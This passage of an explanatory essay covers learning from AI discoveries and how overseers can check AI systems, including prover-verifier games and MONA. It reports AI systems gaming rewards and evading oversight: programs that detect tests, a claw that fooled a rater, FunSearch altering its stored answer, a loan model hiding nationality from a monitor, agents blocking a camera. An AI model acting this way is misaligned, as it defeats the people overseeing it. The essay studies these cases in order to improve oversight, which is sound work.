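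The researchers searched two layers of AlphaZero's network where its own games produced more independent patterns of activity than grandmasters' games did. In one layer, the counts were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games. This 5% difference is a hint that the program has ideas people lack, but it doesn't show that any of the extra patterns are useful.

Most candidates were probably useless, already known, or specific to one position, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another program could learn. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A second copy, trained for comparison on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. This filter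 removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's list of weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and separately from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

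All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. They first solved one set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved a new set based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each set. The researchers didn't name or describe the concepts, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

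| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One concept involved improving the positions of the pieces to prepare for an unusual sacrifice. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the natural square. This took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles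 for this concept at first and two of four after studying the solutions.

The researchers admit that they aren't sure exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmaster could follow each solution and sometimes find the next one, but nobody could state the general idea. This shows that people can learn parts of AlphaZero's play, though they only partly understand them.

### How much four players can show

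All four grandmasters improved, but there was no control group. The researchers could compare their student program with a copy trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied unrelated solutions before taking the second test. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. Seeing a dozen strange solutions might simply have taught the players to look for strange moves. The researchers think players this experienced are less open to that effect, which is plausible but untested.

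The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, or 11 puzzles in total. The published standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts once. With that larger error, the gain would probably still be more than chance, but this would be much less certain.

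Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It can't show what share of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas people could learn, because the filters removed nearly all the candidates before anyone saw them. It also can't show whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas a month later or could have taught them to others.

### Passing a discovery on

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether people can pass on a machine's strategy after the machine is removed. They recruited 1,155 people to play a game on networks of 12 points. Players make ten moves, each along a link that changes their score, and see only the links leading out of their current point.

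Most people avoid losses and look for links worth 200 points that they can follow back and forth. This earns at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. But a player who accepts three early losses of 50 can reach links worth 400 and earn up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650. Programs trained by reinforcement learning found this higher-scoring strategy in about five minutes. They found the cautious human strategy first, much as AlphaGo Zero played human corner sequences before it moved on to others.

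The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three players in the first generation were machines. Players in later generations each saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. They watched that player's moves on four networks, repeated them, tried each network alone and compared the results. They then solved four new networks for the next generation to watch.

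Of the 600 people in the all-human groups, only one found the strategy without help, and four others then learned it from that person. In the groups with machines, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. In nine of these 15 groups, at least one person in the final generation still used the strategy, although only the second generation had watched the machines.

Even where the strategy survived, not everyone learned it. The groups that started with machines scored about 405 points more than the all-human groups in the second generation, but only 229 more in the last. When describing how they played, about 40% of the later players in the groups that started with machines mentioned accepting losses, compared with 2% in the all-human groups. Players could not read one another's descriptions, so they had learned to accept losses by watching and trying.

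A group can keep a strategy that many of its members fail to learn. Suppose each learner succeeds 40% of the time. In a chain of four learners, each taught by the one before, the chance that the strategy reaches the last learner is 0.4⁴, or about 3%. If eight people learn from someone who has mastered it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%. The next generation then has to recognise who succeeded in order to learn from them. In the researchers' simulations, the strategy that machines had discovered almost always disappeared when learners chose their teachers at random.

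### What makes a strategy teachable

The researchers had adjusted the game through a series of small pilots until people could learn the strategy but rarely discovered it on their own. Most of the pilots had about ten people in each condition and changed several things at once, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest what helps people learn.

People struggled when the best strategy required an exact number of losses, so the final version needed only a simple rule: take a loss whenever one is available. In one early pilot, only 4 of 10 people could reproduce the strategy, even though they could read it as well as watch it. Making the written rule more prominent in a later pilot made no clear difference. Most people learned the strategy once the researchers simplified the task and increased the strategy's advantage, but some people then also found it on their own.

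In a later pilot, 7 of 20 people learned the strategy. On some networks, accepting losses earned less than avoiding them, which confused people. After the researchers removed those networks, 9 of 20 copied the strategy without error. Chance could easily explain that difference, but learners would plausibly doubt a rule that sometimes fails for no visible reason.

Some researchers are trying to turn strategies into short rules automatically. Besides their chess rules, Krishnan and colleagues trained a transformer to write short programs for a simulated robot that moves around a grid. The transformer matched or beat an earlier method on five of six tasks, and tried at most 63 programs per task, while the earlier method tried hundreds or thousands. The programs use commands such as "turn left" and "while the front is clear", so a person can read them. But Krishnan and colleagues have not yet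 tested whether reading them makes anyone play better.

Examples can correct a rule that is wrong or too broad. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in *Learn2Play Bench*, where language-model agents played 20 new text games with hidden and often absurd rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents built on the model Kimi K3 generally did best when they kept complete records of earlier attempts instead of summarising them as lessons. In another game, an agent failed to make a gem from one combination of ingredients and then wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. But agents built on Claude Opus 5 scored higher with two of the summarising methods than with complete records.

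People played the same games. The best person's peak scores averaged 84.3, compared with 80.1 for the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5. Over all attempts, though, the agent averaged higher, 61.0 to 53.5. The researchers chose the top players by their peak scores, and the best five averaged 75.1, so the results don't show that people in general learn better. But the top players tried more varied sequences of actions and recovered from setbacks more often, which helps when the best strategy looks wrong at first.

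Quick feedback lets learners find out what they have misunderstood. Professional Go players could check any move with a program within seconds, and players in the network game saw their own result beside their teacher's. But John Roycroft did not master the two-bishops ending even with an endgame table to check every move, because the table gave him no concepts to connect one correct move with the next.

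Learners also need a reason to accept immediate losses. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes that beginners think about an unfamiliar game by imagining simple, shallow versions of how it might go. Somebody who looks only a move or two ahead sees no benefit in taking three losses in a row. In Brinkmann's experiment, the teachers' higher scores gave people a reason to try the strategy anyway. Losing to Libratus gave poker professionals a similar reason to study overbets.

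Some people may not adopt a machine's strategy even if it would raise their average score. Markus Zijlstra understands Diplodocus's German opening and thinks it might raise his average, but he won't play it. Counting only the strategies that people adopt would therefore underestimate how many they can learn.

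## What an overseer can rely on

Go professionals had years to absorb what programs had found, but an overseer (anyone who has to decide whether to use a system or its results) usually has much less time. The overseer may want to know whether a result is correct, why it works, or what the system will do in other situations. Good evidence on one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

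### Correct, explained or predictable

A checker such as Lean can establish that a result is correct, as long as people have stated the question properly. It doesn't explain the result or guarantee that the system's next answer will be correct. But the overseer can check that answer too, and so has less need to predict what the system will do.

Most tasks have no checker, only an outcome measure, such as games won or the strength of an antenna's signal. If a strategy fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n separate tests is

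(1 − p)^n

A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. Passing all 300 is therefore fairly good evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. Equally good evidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would require passing about 30,000 tests in a row.

Even then, the evidence covers only conditions like those in the tests. KataGo could have won thousands more ordinary games without revealing its weakness to ring attacks. Systems can also come to behave differently under test. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Claus Wilke and colleagues tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. Wilke's team tested every mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to detect the test environment and stop copying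 there.

An accurate explanation shows why a strategy works and helps people predict when it will fail. But a plausible explanation may be wrong about the system, as when Claude claimed to have carried the 1, or about the subject, as with the 940-page proof that failed when people translated it into Lean. An overseer can test an explanation by using it to predict something new, or by changing the part that supposedly matters. Zhou and Sengupta tested a model's explanations of radio chips by using them to repair faulty designs.

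### What different tasks allow

The features of a task that make its solutions more or less familiar also affect which kinds of oversight will work. In the table, "experiment" means that researchers compared conditions or repeated runs, "cases" means individual examples, and "argument" means reasoning that nobody has tested directly.

| Feature of the task | What an overseer can do | Support |
|---|---|---|
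| Few near-optimal solutions | Expect a known solution and investigate anything else | Argument |
| Many near-optimal solutions | Test each trained system separately, since equal scores can hide different behaviour | Experiment (retrained image classifiers) |
| Physical limits shared with people or animals | Use their behaviour as a rough guide, but not their inner workings | Experiment (robot gaits, artificial ear) |
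| Need for partners | Test the system with unfamiliar partners, including people | Experiment (Hanabi) |
| Strong human prior | Predict behaviour roughly from what people do | Experiment (Diplomacy) |
| Faithful simulator | Test designs and take them apart before building them | Cases (quantum optics; Thompson's circuit, where simulation failed) |
| Short explanation | Teach people the rule and use their predictions | Experiment (Island Game, network game) |
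| Available checker | Accept single results without understanding them | Cases (Lean proofs) |

The experiments mostly show how a feature affects the strategies that optimizers find or that people can learn. They don't show that overseers who follow this advice make better decisions, so that claim is supported only by argument in every row.

People can accept a proof that has no short explanation if a program can check it. A household robot is harder to oversee. Its physical limits resemble people's, and if its developers train it on recordings of people, much of what it does will look familiar. But its simulator will leave out many things that happen in real homes, and no program can check whether it tidied a kitchen the way its owner wanted. Its overseer would need long trials in many different homes and a way to stop the robot when it did something wrong.

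### Strangeness as an alarm

An overseer who can't follow every action might examine only the unusual ones. In an invented example, a system takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. Six of the harmful actions look unusual, and so do about 200 (2%) of the harmless ones. The overseer would examine about 206 actions, of which only about 3% are harmful, and would miss the other four harmful ones.

Such an alarm is still useful. A flagged action is about 29 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, and people can review 206 actions much more easily than 10,000. Fewer false alarms would save reviewers work but wouldn't catch more harm. If only 0.2% of the good actions looked unusual, the alarm would flag about 26 actions, and 23% of them would be harmful, but it would still miss the same 4 harmful actions.

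Reviewers also have to recognise harm. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which proposes keeping agents to plans that people understand, uses Move 37 to show why this is hard. AlphaGo could safely learn such a baffling move because winning at Go is a perfectly specified goal. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy could be a discovery, or it could score well only because it led to a situation the designers hadn't considered, and people can't always tell which. An overseer who blocked every flagged action in the example would lose about 200 good ones, possibly including the best.

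The alarm may stop working if developers also use it in training. Suppose the system learns to make five of the six unusual harmful actions look ordinary. Nine harmful actions now pass, but flags fall only from 206 to 201, so the overseer may not notice. In a simple case that Dharna and colleagues describe, a person watching a screen judged how well a robot claw handled an object. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so the claw only seemed to be handling the object.

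### Training a model to convince a weaker one

Developers can also train a system to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They use "legibility" to mean only that a reader can tell whether a solution is correct.

Their method is a game between a large language model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, whose initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power. Each round has two stages:

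1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and those of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions, so the prover has to find new tricks. Ideally, training would end with a helpful prover that is always correct and convincing, and a verifier that accepts no wrong solution from any prover. In practice, the researchers look for a good approximation of this.

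The most successful version of the reward is positive only for correct solutions that the verifier scores above average. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem, and the verifier scores them 5, 4, 2 and 1, for an average of 3. If the first is correct, it earns 2, the amount by which its score exceeds the average. If the second is wrong, it earns −1, even though its score is also above average. The other two each earn −1, even if they are correct, because their scores are below average.

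OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example of how the sneaky prover's solutions changed between rounds. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and reached 75. Every multiplication was now correct, so a reader had to compare the solution with the question to find the mistake.

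The researchers then tested whether solutions that were easier for the small model to check were also easier for people. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements. For comparison, they trained another prover only to get correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, began to include several methods for each problem and later became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from less heavily trained models. People's accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where an overseer most needs to spot mistakes.

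After the full prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems. But the prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did under training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracy at 60% with prover-verifier training and 80% with training for correctness alone. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

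The training needs problems with known answers, and it worked only with some sizes of verifier. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and training with it produced solutions that were accurate but hard to read. Nobody has shown what size of verifier would be a suitable substitute for an expert reading a research proof. The experiment covered only easy problems and very quick judgements. The evidence that later sneaky solutions fooled people more often is weaker, because it came from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become more practised or tired.

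Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee tested a version of this idea with smaller models. They trained a solver to answer correctly, then trained a translator to put its solutions into a checkable form without changing the answers. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in a version of the original game. That prover couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may account for part of the difference. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

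The translator also keeps the solver's mistakes. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, so an overseer would depend on the verifier to reject those solutions. Even a correct translation may not show how the solver found its answer, so it does little to help the overseer predict what the solver will do on a different problem.

### Rewarding a plan before its results

In prover-verifier games, the verifier judges one finished solution at a time. An agent that takes several steps can use an early step to make a later one look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this multi-step reward hacking, a form of specification gaming that works only when the agent combines two or more steps. Their remedy is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA).

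Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by its own reward plus all the rewards that follow, sometimes giving later ones less weight:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA judges it only by

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens next. The training itself is short-sighted, so any planning that it rewards has to make sense to the overseer beforehand.

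In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. The tests earned a reward of up to 0.1 for being valid and correct, and the program earned up to 1 for passing them. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both earn the full 0.1, but the program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The total reward is then 0.7 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 0.1 in both cases, so trivial tests bring no advantage.

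The real results followed this pattern in ten runs of each method. Ordinary training produced simple tests and programs that passed them, but the programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had hidden from the model. MONA's programs scored lower on the model's own tests and higher on the hidden ones. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve, which may have affected how it learned.

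In another experiment, on hidden information, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the rewritten version. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged it. In one example, it described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA-trained model's did not change.

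The model may have hidden nationality for some reason other than the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still used its hidden code. They suspect that earlier training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model's reasoning is open just because nobody has penalised the model for what it writes.

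MONA also depends on approval that isn't based on outcomes. When the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used its result as the approval, the hidden code came back. Asking better forecasters has a similar risk. If traders in a prediction market noticed the code and correctly predicted a high score, the overseer would approve the plan without knowing why it worked.

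### What the approval costs

An agent trained with MONA can outperform people. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the overseer's approval equals the result an expert would get from that point on, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the expert. But the agent may miss good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues say Move 37 would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn this way.

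MONA also does not prevent single-step cheating. In the programming task, the model could write a program that contained the answers to the tests. The model may also find a multi-step cheat whose first step happens to earn a high immediate reward. Judging individual steps takes expertise, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each addition to a reward gives the system something new to exploit.

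*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) later examined the quality of the approval. An agent on a small grid has to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees the box go in. An agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Using the original team's published data, Heath confirmed that agents cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training. Under MONA with ideal approval, they never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

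Real overseers don't have ideal approval, so Heath replaced it with the predictions of a simple trained model. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that MONA stays safe with imperfect approval, because an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. Heath also trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once.

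### Whether to require strategies people can follow

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight, and MONA is meant to keep agents inside it. The case for doing so is strongest when the goal leaves out something that matters. An outcome measure can't reveal such a gap, because a strategy that exploits it scores well. Developers often change the reward after they notice bad behaviour, but they may never notice it in a strategy they can't follow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly identifies rewards based only on final outcomes as a weakness in long tasks.

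Dharna and colleagues describe an example from a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. Google DeepMind and physicists in Lausanne trained a controller that kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which some of the physicists had thought impossible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, and this put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Nobody had thought to forbid this strategy because no engineer would have tried it. The physicists asked the team not to use it again.

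Accepting an unexplained strategy is easiest to justify when people can check the result directly. NASA could measure its antenna's signal without knowing what each bend was for. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. Requiring an explanation first would have delayed the benefits of both. Asking for readable solutions can also reduce accuracy, since on Kirchner and colleagues' problems the more readable model got about 20 fewer correct answers in every 100.

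People's understanding is also fallible. An overseer can approve a bad plan because it sounds sensible, whereas Lean rejects a false proof however well it is written. People often can't understand a strange result until they have seen it. Mario Krenn's team worked out its general method for quantum experiments only after its program produced a design that Krenn thought impossible. A program limited to designs the team already understood would not have found that design.

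Both sides have to deal with faulty checks. A correct proof of the wrong statement is useless, and an automatic scorer is unreliable if the system can tamper with it. One of FunSearch's programs found where the computer stored the correct answer and changed that answer to make the task easier. People who accept unexplained solutions therefore still need to understand the check and prevent the system from tampering with it.

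How much a failure would cost also matters. If an unexplained strategy gains g when it works and loses L when it fails, it is worth using on average when its chance of failure is below

g / (g + L)

If a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the highest acceptable failure rate is 1%, and 300 tests without a failure would be fairly good evidence that the strategy meets it. If a failure does a million times as much harm as a success does good, the overseer would need about three million tests without a failure, all in conditions like those of real use. Testing can therefore justify using a strange antenna much more easily than it can justify giving an unexplained system control of a power grid.

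The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They proposed it for much more capable systems whose bad behaviour people might not be able to detect or correct. The argument for accepting unexplained results covers those systems only if people can check what they do. Where no reliable check exists and a mistake could be disastrous, requiring a plan that people can follow seems worth a considerable loss of performance. This requirement would add little safety for a finished proof with a sound checker.

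The tokamak falls between these cases because the physicists could measure the plasma but had not specified everything that might damage the machine. They recognised the danger without fully understanding the neural network, since they could see which coils it used and knew what those coils were for. They removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it, and the new controller kept the plasma stable without straining the machine.
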